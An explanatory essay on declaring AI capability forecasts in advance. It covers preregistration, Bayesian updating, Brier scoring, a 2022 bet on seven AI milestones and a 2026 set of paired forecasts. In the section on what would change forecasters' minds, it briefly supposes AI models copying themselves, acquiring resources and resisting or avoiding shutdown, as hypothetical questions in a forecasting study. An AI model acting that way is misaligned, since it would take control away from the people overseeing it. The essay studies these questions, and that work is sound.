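# Predeclared Null Predictions About Frontier AI: Capability Thresholds Set in Advance and What Happened to Them

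## What is a null prediction about AI, and why declare it in advance?

A null prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) states that no AI system will do a specific thing by a certain date, or that a particular model cannot do it yet. Both sceptics of AI and the companies that build it make these predictions, the companies because they have to argue that a new model is safe enough to release. A null prediction is useful only if someone could show it to be wrong, and much of what people say about the limits of AI can't be tested in this way.

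In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) contrasts the claim "AIs can never reason" with "An AI system will never beat a human at Go." The first is impossible to refute, because a critic can always reply that whatever a system did was not really reasoning. The second can be refuted by one match, because Go has rules and a winner. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Carlini also criticizes enthusiasts for vagueness when they announce that AI will be as smart as people with PhDs, since they could predict that it will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley.

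Carlini's remedy was a questionnaire of about thirty questions. Half ask for the probability that something will happen, and the rest ask for a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. Carlini promised to email respondents every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them what they had said. Asking for probabilities helps distinguish confident mistakes from guesses. If an event happens, a respondent who gave it a 2% chance had a mistaken picture of the field, while one who gave it 40% had already acknowledged that they were more or less guessing.

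"Null prediction" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Forecasters usually talk about questions or milestones, and companies usually talk about capability thresholds. The word "null" echoes the null hypothesis in statistics, the assumption of no relationship that researchers try to reject with an experiment. The analogy is loose because people who make null predictions about AI usually believe them.

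### The parts of a null prediction

A complete null prediction specifies six things: the capability, the systems that count, the test conditions, the date, the judge, and what follows if the prediction fails. A recent list of forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra shows why each is needed. In January 2026, she picked an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. Her forecasts for the harder tasks therefore amount to null predictions held with about 80% confidence. She scored all ten forecasts that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

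One of the harder tasks was to win at the video game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player with fifty hours of practice. That win rate is the threshold, and a breach occurs when a system reaches it. Under Carlini's questionnaire, any system that works without human input counts, including a language model with internet access and the ability to run programs. Cotra excluded models with special training for the game and allowed only a generic scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. By August, one project's agents had won six of ten runs of Slay the Spire at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels up. The project's scaffold seemed to be highly tuned to that game, so even a much better record would not have been a breach under Cotra's rules.

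The conditions of the test include the tasks and the effort behind the attempt. The tasks often come from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which lets different people run the same test on different models. The effort, called elicitation, includes the prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. Any claim that a model cannot do something therefore depends on how much effort testers made. Cotra had also forecast that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests. By August she could not say whether it could. She thought an agent might manage it if someone put more work into the scaffold and spent more on computing than the party was worth.

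A null prediction needs a deadline to be proved right, because a claim that AI will never do something can only be proved wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of current AI methods, predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a set list by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* could mark that correct when the year was over.

Resolution criteria are the written rules by which a judge settles a bet or a forecasting question. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) contains a template for writing forecasting questions from news articles, which covers the exact conditions, the date, the source that will settle the matter, and even whether an answer that is a date must be precise to the day or only to the year. Forecasts made in conversation rarely come with any of this. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic,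 said in 2025 that within three to six months AI would be writing 90 percent of the code. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this false "in the relevant sense", on the ground that counting lines of code is not the relevant measure. A commenter questioned that reading of what Amodei had meant, and neither side could settle the disagreement because no criteria had been recorded.

A criterion can also fail to capture what its writer meant. Another of Cotra's harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By the summer, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and she decided the prediction had failed. Readers objected that the agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper. Cotra, who had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, concluded that AI had beaten the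 prediction "in spirit". That is a reasonable way to judge one's own forecast, but it would be much less comfortable if a large bet or a product release depended on the result.

### Who pays for a breach

The consequences of a breach depend on the form of the prediction. In a bet or a personal forecast, the person who made it loses money or reputation. Someone can also make a null prediction by accepting another person's bet. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to stake up to 100k on his company building human-level AI by the end of 2025, and anyone who accepted would have held a null prediction and won. Many forecasters risk only their reputations. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, for example, is a self-assessment of the forecasts in the scenario *AI 2027*.

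If the event happens, everyone on a forecasting platform who gave it a low probability loses some points, or some money on platforms that trade in it. Metaculus is the usual example of such a platform. In 2019, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 of them had resolved unambiguously by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Some of the questions ran for more than six years.

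An AI company that sets a trigger level in its safety policy, such as Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, promises to have stronger safeguards in place once a model reaches the stated capability. The company often also designs the test and interprets the result, which gives it a conflict of interest. A forecaster who grades her own predictions has a similar conflict, but less at stake.

### What preregistration guards against

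Scientists' version of declaring a prediction in advance is called preregistration. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* gives it three features: researchers specify a study's design and analysis beforehand, post the plan, before seeing the outcomes, in a repository where others can find it, and report every analysis they planned. Medical researchers had been registering clinical trials for years before psychologists took up the practice in response to a run of failed replications. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts the best-known replication effort, in which 97% of the original psychology studies had reported statistically significant results but only 36% of the repeats did.

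Preregistration guards against presenting an explanation made afterwards as a prediction. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, call such an explanation a postdiction. Researchers can sincerely believe they predicted an outcome, because hindsight bias makes it look more predictable once it has happened. The paper's authors do not think dishonesty is the main cause. Vague predictions make the mistake easy. In one of their examples, a biomedical researcher predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, finds that one has improved, and decides that this was the one that mattered. Somebody who predicts that AI will not "really" do mathematics can likewise decide later which evidence counts.

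The other fault is moving the goalposts. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* describes the scientific form, outcome switching, in which researchers replace the outcome they planned to measure with one that gives a more appealing result. In arguments about AI, the equivalent is deciding, just after a program has won at Go, that Go never required much intelligence. The new view may be correct. People who have written down a threshold can still change their minds about what a test measures, but their old view stays on record next to the new one.

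When somebody made a claim can affect how much we should believe it, even if the claim and the evidence are the same either way. Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* illustrates this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Patrick Maher. Someone flips a coin 99 times. Peter correctly predicts every flip, while Adel writes down each result after seeing it. Both then predict that the hundredth flip will land heads. Their lists of a hundred results are identical, but it is sensible to be nearly certain of Peter's prediction and to give Adel's a probability of one half, because Peter evidently has a method that works. Judging a method this way requires knowing its failures too, since an observer who sees only the successes will overrate it. For example, ten correct public forecasts are weak evidence of skill if the forecaster made fifty in private.

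Evidence can support a theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed. Astronomers knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity, and physicists still counted it as strong support for the theory. Many philosophers, Choi reports, therefore ask whether the scientist used the data to build the theory. The date on a document is a practical substitute for that test, but it can mislead. A company that declares a threshold after privately testing its new model has not made a prediction, even if its document has the right date.

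A prediction also has to specify which result would count against it. *Reply to Ledgerwood*, a response to a critic who wanted to treat predictions and analysis plans as separate uses of preregistration, argues that a prediction without an analysis plan is "inert for falsification" because nobody has fixed that result. In a null prediction, the resolution criteria and test conditions specify it.

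### Stated and registered predictions

Researchers can write a prediction down in advance and still be unable to prove to others that they did. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, a method for testing whether language models follow a given rulebook, forecast that between 60% and 90% of the obligations they extracted from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act would be ones that an AI system could itself obey or break. They measured 39.3%. Their main text says they "pre-registered" the range, but in an appendix they withdraw the word in favor of stated predictions. They had fixed the numbers in their code before the run, but no third party could verify that they had not altered them since. They report the miss anyway, reasoning that this is more useful to readers than quietly dropping the prediction.

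*Layered Mutability* (2026), a paper on AI agents that modify themselves, similarly admits that its preregistration, a decision rule recorded in a code repository, is "self-asserted" until an outside archive holds the record. This is fair, because whoever controls a repository can rewrite its dates. The researchers recorded the rule two days before a pilot run, and 42 seconds after recording the verdict, they corrected the script that applies it.

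Stronger proof is easy to get. For *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), the researchers computed a hash of their plans, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and recorded it in the Bitcoin blockchain, whose entries are very hard to backdate. For three steps of the study, however, the Bitcoin record came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to rely on the researchers' own logs for those steps. A timestamp also shows only that a file existed by a certain time, not what its writer already knew.

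Someone also has to check that the prediction was declared in advance. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues published a paper that credited preregistration, among other practices, with producing highly replicable findings. Choi recounts that they had not preregistered their main causal claim, and that the criticism led to a retraction. While they were still looking for the missing document, the blog post *Of course it's preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) suggested that the appearance of rigour had satisfied many reviewers, perhaps because of the reputation of authors such as Nosek. Forecasting platforms have an advantage here because the platform, not the forecaster, keeps the dated record.

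### Objections to preregistration in AI work

Preregistration remains unusual in AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that the field's research venues do not require it, and that workshops devoted to it at the NeurIPS conference in 2020 and 2021 drew few submissions. Vaccaro argues for preregistering behavioural experiments on AI agents, and supports the argument with a simulation. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number just seen, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse, so an experimenter who reports only one combination could choose it to support any of these results. Capability testers have the same freedom, and one who wants to find an ability absent need only try a few weak prompts.

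The economist John Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. They say it suits fields where experiments are too expensive to run in hundreds of variants. Vaccaro counters that cheap experiments are the ones a researcher can repeat until something works, without leaving a trace. Her argument seems stronger, although cheap experiments do help outsiders check a company's claim that its public model cannot do something.

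A second objection is that people can cheat by testing many versions in private and registering only the one that worked. Vaccaro would have researchers disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. She concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a record makes lying riskier. This is a partial answer at best. The objection is much weaker for predictions about next year's models, because nobody can run a pilot on a system that does not exist yet.

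Others worry that committing to predictions in advance will prevent chance discoveries, which have given AI research some of its most important findings. Vaccaro replies convincingly that researchers can still explore, provided they label the results as exploration and test them properly afterwards.

A more serious doubt is whether preregistration works at all. In 2017 Nosek and colleagues acknowledged that there was not yet enough experimental evidence that it makes findings more reproducible, and Choi finds the evidence still contested. A study of 16 preregistered psychology papers found that researchers often departed from their plans. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, which cites that study, adds that following a faulty plan can be just as bad as departing from a plan. Most of the 355 researchers surveyed by Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) in *A survey on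 how preregistration affects the research workflow* thought preregistration improved their projects but also added work.

A null prediction's threshold may look sensible when it is set but turn out three years later to measure the wrong thing. Nosek and colleagues recommend that researchers keep the original plan and report and explain each departure from it, so that readers can judge the change. Vaccaro also allows changes that follow a rule written beforehand. For example, if a model gets more than 90% of the pilot questions right, the experimenters switch to a harder set that they have already prepared.

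## How much should a breach, or the absence of one, change anyone's mind?

A breach should change people's minds only if it was more likely under one view of AI than under another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows by how much. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

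The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

Suppose someone thinks AI progress is either fast or slow and gives each a 50% chance, so the odds are 1 to 1. They judge that a null prediction has an 80% chance of being breached if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio of a breach is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. If a breach occurs, the odds become 4 to 1, and their belief in fast progress rises to 80%. If no breach occurs, the ratio is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1/4, and their belief falls to 20%.

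With a higher bar, survival counts for much less. Suppose the probability of a breach is 0.08 if progress is fast and 0.02 if it is slow. The ratio is still 4, so a breach would again raise the belief in fast progress from 50% to 80%. Survival would lower it only to about 48%, because survival was likely either way. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will not do something extremely hard therefore earns much less credit than they would lose by being wrong.

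Some null predictions provide no evidence for either side when they come true. People who believe in fast progress and people who believe in slow progress are equally confident that no AI system will become a head of state next year. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and even fifty years of correct predictions would leave the odds unchanged. If one side gave the prediction a 99% chance of holding and the other 98%, it would still take nearly seventy independent confirmations to double the odds. Similarly, a breach tells us little when a benchmark is near its ceiling, because everyone expects the next model to pass.

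### What forecasters said would move them

People can state in advance how much a breach would change their minds. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in 2023 who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse with no recovery. The median estimate was 0.1% among the eleven sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), and 25% among the eleven "concerned" participants. The researchers asked both groups how likely each of more than thirty events was by 2030, and what they would think about the risk if it happened. From these responses they calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person should expect learning the answer to change their belief.

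One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, or another open problem of similar standing. The median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if this happened and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group would become slightly less worried, at 20% instead of about 24%. Both groups had in effect said in advance that the event would be almost worthless as evidence about catastrophe.

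Sceptics would have reacted much more strongly if METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group had found that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Their median estimate would have risen tenfold, to 1%. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance, and they could not consistently expect large changes of mind very often. Under Bayes' rule, a person's belief today must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after the result, weighted by how likely each result is, so someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1%.

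This partly explains why the study found no question that would settle the argument. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The figures are rough, since each group had eleven members and most forecasts took ten minutes or less, but they are still useful as a record of what these people thought before the evidence arrived.

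### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has been perfect. Now suppose that the judge misses 20% of real breaches, and declares a breach in 10% of the cases where none occurred. In the original example, the probability of a declared breach is:

- if progress is fast, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66
- if progress is slow, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 2.75. A declared breach now raises belief in fast progress to 73% instead of 80%, and the lack of one lowers it to 31% instead of 20%.

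Only false declarations weaken the evidence from a declared breach. If the judge's only errors were missed breaches, the ratio would still be 4, because the misses would reduce both probabilities by the same proportion. Misses weaken the evidence from a prediction's survival.

False declarations weaken the evidence much more when the bar is high, so proper checking matters more for a surprising breach. With breach probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, the same careless judge reduces the ratio from 4 to less than 1.4, because most of the declared breaches would be false.

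How easily a breach can be verified depends on the field. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), Barnett and Besiroglu used scores on APPS, a set of programming problems, as one of their conditions. Barnett later learned that code could pass all of its test cases without being correct. Mathematical results can be checked far more reliably. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians then ran it through several checkers, so it could be wrong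 only if every checker had an unnoticed bug.

Two people can also read the same declared breach differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that someone who expects AI to be harmless may assume that a "yes" on whether an AI resisted shutdown would be true only in a technical sense, while someone who expects danger will imagine something alarming. Their likelihood ratios differ before anything has happened, and the result may not bring them closer together.

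### Bundled predictions

Barnett and Besiroglu bet that at most one of seven events would happen by the start of 2026. Such a bet can look safe when each event is unlikely, but the chance of winning it falls quickly as each event becomes more likely.

If the events are independent and each has a 15% chance, the chance that none happens is 0.85 to the power of 7, or 32%. The chance that exactly one happens is 7 × 0.15 × 0.85 to the power of 6, or 40%. The bundle therefore survives about 72% of the time. If each event has a 30% chance, the bundle survives only about 33% of the time (8% plus 25%). Someone who put each event's chance at 15% when it was really 30% would therefore expect the bundle to survive when it would probably fail.

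Events in AI are rarely independent, because the same improvements in models tend to raise many scores together. At the extreme, either all seven events happen or none do, so the bundle is as likely to survive as a null prediction about any one of them.

| Chance of each event | Bundle survives if events are independent | Bundle survives if all happen or none do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 95% |
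| 15% | 72% | 85% |
| 30% | 33% | 70% |

Correlation between the events makes a breach less likely when the events are fairly likely, because the breaches are concentrated in the same few futures. When the events have a 5% chance, correlation slightly raises the chance of a breach, because one unlikely surge in progress would cause them all at once.

Correlation also affects what people can learn. Suppose each event has a 30% chance if progress is fast and a 15% chance if it is slow. If the events are independent, a breach of the bundle has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If they always occur together, the ratio is only 2, the same as for one event, because the other six add no information.

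A yes-or-no verdict on a bundle also discards information. If the events are independent, exactly two of the seven happening would favour fast progress by a ratio of only 1.5, while five would favour it by nearly 22, yet both count as breaches under the terms of the bet. A report on a bundle should therefore give the count and name the events. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar difficulty with its questions. It had not asked participants how the events were correlated, so it could not work out how they would react to several happening together.

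### Scoring a whole record

One prediction is little evidence about the person who made it, so forecasters are usually better judged on many. The most common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Williams reports that superforecasters surveyed in 2026 gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of the year. After the Riemann proof, that forecast scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81. It would have scored 0.01 if the year had ended without a solution. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

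A 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81 if the event happens, which looks terrible, but such events should happen one time in ten. If a forecaster says 10% on ten questions and one event happens, the average score is 0.09, which is good. If three happen, the average is 0.25, the same as for saying 50% every time. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 by saying so and 0.10 by saying zero.

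The Brier score depends heavily on the choice of questions. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred absurd events will get a nearly perfect score without showing any skill, so comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same questions.

Selective counting is worse, because it can make a bad record look excellent. If a sceptic makes ten null predictions at 90% confidence and four fail, the score over all ten is 0.33, which is worse than the score for saying 50% every time. If the sceptic later mentions only the six that survived, the score becomes 0.01.

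Enthusiasts can do the same thing with unlikely predictions. If they make twenty independent predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, there is an 88% chance that at least one will, and it will look remarkable to anyone who never heard about the other nineteen.

The remedy is to grade the full list under rules that make it hard to reinterpret a failed prediction as correct. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the future of AI, and states in advance what would change each verdict. It grades ambiguous claims by the meaning a careful reader would have taken from them in 2024, rather than the one easiest to defend now. The grader still has to choose that meaning, but readers can see the rule and challenge it.

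### "The test was too easy"

People whose predictions fail usually have an explanation. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who co-wrote the 2023 study, had earlier examined how political experts reacted when events proved them wrong. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists some of the defences he recorded: the timing was off, it was a close call, or it was bad luck.

Tetlock also compared how far experts changed their minds with how far Bayes' rule required them to. He classed them as "foxes", who draw on many ideas, or "hedgehogs", who rely on one big one. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that surprised foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and surprised hedgehogs about 19%. If Bayes' rule called for a move from 50% to 80%, a typical fox would stop near 68% and a typical hedgehog near 56%.

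Scientists who test a dispute jointly with their opponents do not always change their minds. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of respondents reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

People whose AI predictions are breached often argue that the breach shows the test was easy, not that the system was strong. They are sometimes right. Barnett had taken other people's word that MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, was very difficult. After a model scored much higher on it than earlier models had, he downloaded the problems and found that many required little more than putting numbers into a formula. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and weak model. He concluded that the benchmark was "surprisingly easy"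 and changed his forecasts for AI by only a few years. An opponent in the bet replied that if existing models had been capable of this all along, Barnett had underestimated them, and that this was a reason to expect faster progress.

Both could be partly right. To the first example, we could add a 25% chance that the test is so easy that AI will pass it whether progress is fast or slow. The probability of a breach then becomes 0.85 if progress is fast and 0.40 if it is slow, a ratio of about 2.1. This doubt about the test makes a breach weaker evidence of fast progress, but a breach still raises belief in fast progress from 50% to 68%. It also raises the belief that the test was easy from 25% to 40%.

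Saying that a breached test was easy is a fair defence if someone could have checked this before the breach. MATH qualifies, because anyone could have read the problems. An easy test makes the breach weaker evidence about AI, but it does not improve the forecaster's record. Barnett accepted this, calling his mistake carelessness and saying he would still pay if he lost. If the only evidence that a test was easy is that a machine passed it, the defence is an excuse, because no result could ever count against the sceptic. Carlini makes this complaint about the claim that AIs can never reason.

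It helps to check whether the person will name a harder test and bet again. Barnett's opponent offered to replace MATH with something closer to what Barnett had thought it measured. Barnett declined, saying he knew of no other good dataset, which was an honest answer but left his view of the models without a new test.

Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so it was clearly hard, but people disagree about what the proof implies about AI in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, called it the result "named, in advance, as the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Naming it in advance rules out a threshold invented afterwards, but the likelihood ratio is large only if the proof would be much less likely in a world where AI is not dangerous. Williams points out that the necessary ability may not extend far beyond abstract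 fields like mathematics and coding, in which case the proof would be weak evidence of danger.

The sceptics of 2023 can credibly make this argument because they said in advance that such a result would barely change their estimate of the risk. Someone who would have called the proof decisive in 2023 but now calls it narrow needs to show what they have since learned about mathematics or AI, besides the proof's existence.

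## What happened when people wrote down what AI would not do?

### The bet on seven events

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who study AI progress, offered their bet in April 2022 in reply to a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's author saw more than a 30% chance that AI would reach "extremely dangerous levels of capability" within three to seven years, which Barnett and Besiroglu thought was strongly overstated. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven events would happen, either by 1 January 2026 at even odds or by 1 January 2030 at three to one in their favour.

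Before the bet was over, Barnett went back through the list and explained what he now thought of each item.

| Event | What would count | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | An average above 80% in every subject | Guessing already scores 25%, and models were on course to pass 90% within a few years |
| A huge training run | More than 10^30 operations, or hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices, for a single model | Likely if computing kept doubling every six months |
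| MATH, competition problems | Above 90%, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| APPS, programming problems | Above 80% on the competition-level problems at the first attempt, passing every test case | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | A gold medal | Gold was perhaps easier than he had been told |
| A dishwashing robot | Washes, unloads and stacks dishes at close to human speed, with errors in under 1% of tests | Still a good prediction |
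| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

He was "quite shocked" that he had reasoned so poorly about almost every item. He had also expected more people to bet against him, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen the predictions were weak.

Only two people took the bet. Tomás B. took the 2026 version, with $500 at stake on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500. On those terms, Barnett and Besiroglu would make money on average if their chance of winning was better than one in four, so making the bet showed only that they thought it was. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose, which means he thought the 2030 null prediction was probably false.

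The odds also made refusals hard to interpret. Helm-Burger needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two events would happen, so someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance could decline without contradiction. Another reader pointed out that a winner would have earned 33% on money locked up for eight years, less than an index fund would probably pay, and that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe. The economist Bryan Caplan had avoided the last problem in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky by paying him in advance. Yudkowsky pays Caplan back with winnings if the world is still here in 2030.

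Within months, Barnett started to doubt that he would win. After the jump in MATH scores, he put his chances at 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, and in November 2022 he said he would probably lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both paid.

The concessions ended the bet without a ruling. They were forecasts of its outcome and did not mean that two of the seven events had happened. Barnett wrote that he did not think he had lost yet, but that he almost certainly would, and that any win would probably be on a technicality. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, which averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. One of his opponents accepted the money on the understanding that he could give it back if progress turned out to be slower.

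The forecasts were right. On a plain reading, at least two of the events had happened by the start of 2026. The best models had passed 90% on MATH, and AI models had reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO, although Planned Obsolescence notes that none of them solved the hardest problem. The losing side could still have disputed the MATH result, because the terms excluded any model that had trained on the test questions, and outsiders can rarely rule that out when the questions have been on the internet for years. That objection would not have worked for the IMO, which sets new questions every summer.

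The other five are less clear. Average scores on MMLU were well above 80%, but one weak subject would be enough to miss the threshold. No known training run had come near 10^30 operations, and the $1 billion alternative depends on costs that companies keep private. The predictions about the two physical tasks appear to have held. For Tesla, the count had to include mistakes that a human driver corrected in time, which crash statistics leave out. Barnett had come to think this bar was low, but that judgment may have been too harsh.

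A reader argued that such an early defeat should make Barnett accept the view he had bet against. Barnett disagreed. Over two years, his median date for an AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He said his basic model had not changed, because regulation, war and other obstacles could still keep impressive software from transforming the world, but 23 years is a large revision. His distinction between benchmarks and economic effects is more credible than most excuses because he had made it in the comments soon after offering the bet. But it means the bet could not have tested the disagreement that prompted it.

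### Ten tasks for 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecasts usefully pair an easier task with a harder one in the same area. If AI does the easier task and fails at the harder one, readers learn roughly where its ability ends. She scored the forecasts on 13 August, also in Planned Obsolescence, four and a half months before the deadline.

| Area | About 80% likely | In August | About 20% likely | In August |
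|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film with at least two characters | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
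| Making games | Make a two-hour visual novel, a simple story game, as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make a much longer or better game, comparable to two named favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 IMO | Done | Write a paper fit for a leading journal or conference | "Beaten in spirit" |

AI clearly completed the mathematics task in the easier column, with several systems getting a perfect score of 42 at the IMO in July. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps and several months of play. In June, its successor Fable finished another game in the series in about 50 hours, close to the time Cotra thought a ten-year-old would need.

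Cotra delegated much of the checking to two models, Fable and Sol, whose answers sometimes differed. Fable's answer was that AI had probably organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone writing about it, while Sol's was that AI had not yet done so. Fable also initially credited AI with making the four-minute film, but when Cotra asked both models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Anyone who had accepted Fable's first answer would have wrongly concluded that the prediction had failed.

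No one had documented an AI-organised party or wedding, but Cotra said it was unclear whether the party prediction had been falsified and called the wedding prediction "very clearly far from falsified." The distinction is reasonable. A company that could plan weddings without human help would advertise it, and Cotra thought she would certainly have heard about the first such wedding, whereas few people would publicise a child's party.

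She had also written a rule in January that reduces the doubt about the party. In ambiguous cases, the AI could spend about as much on computing as a human would charge for the same work, so an agent that succeeded only at several times the price of a party planner would not count. Some doubt will remain until somebody tries it.

Her wording for Slay the Spire 2 seems to have shifted slightly. The January list, as reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the AI with a top player and allows it some time to learn, as a human would have. The version she quoted in August specifies a top player with fifty hours of practice, a threshold that is clearer and probably lower. The change made no difference because the agents were far below either standard, but if the result had been closer, people could have disagreed about which version was the prediction.

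Cotra admitted that she had set the two film thresholds too close together, since making four coherent minutes may be most of the difficulty of making a ten-minute film. If two tasks need nearly the same ability, it makes little sense to call one four times as likely as the other.

Her overall impression was that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Only one of her five null predictions was breached, and that breach is disputed, which is about what her probabilities implied for the whole year. Someone who gives five events a 20% chance each should expect one of them to happen, and if the events are independent, the chance of at least one is 67%. The stronger evidence of speed is that the breach came by the summer and that her separate forecast for METR's time horizon had looked too cautious by March.

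Cotra did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for the more extreme outcomes on her list, such as the 10% she had given to near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year. She had picked the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she thought made them disproportionately easy for AI.

### Mathematics since August

Most of the news since August concerns the mathematics paper, which readers had doubted AI agents could write up. In October, the First Proof Project's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) tested a similar task. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but not published, five AI systems got one attempt at each, and about thirty referees graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct but unreadable proof could no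 longer pass as a good paper. Even a perfect score would fall short of Cotra's threshold, though, because the mathematicians had chosen the problems, while an author starting from scratch has to find a question worth asking, and because each problem had a known proof of at most twelve pages.

The mathematics in November's Riemann proof far exceeded the quality Cotra's threshold required. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the proof extends to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a much larger family of functions. But Alpöge worked on it with Claude, and Cotra's threshold was a paper that AI writes from scratch. The remaining doubt is about how much of the work a human did and who could write it up. In August, Cotra had remarked that AI agents' writing was still so poor that the prediction might survive the year on a strict reading. All ten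 forecasts run until the end of 31 December.

### Can AI out-forecast trained people?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The prediction applied "particularly" to teams, and above all to people equipped with simple automated tools. The essay made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

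Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned that AI can far surpass people only where human limitations matter a great deal, as in chess. World events involve so much chance that even an ideal forecaster would often be wrong, and they think trained people are already close to the limit. Scott Alexander, a blogger who usually disagrees with them, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and has not found a decisive refutation.

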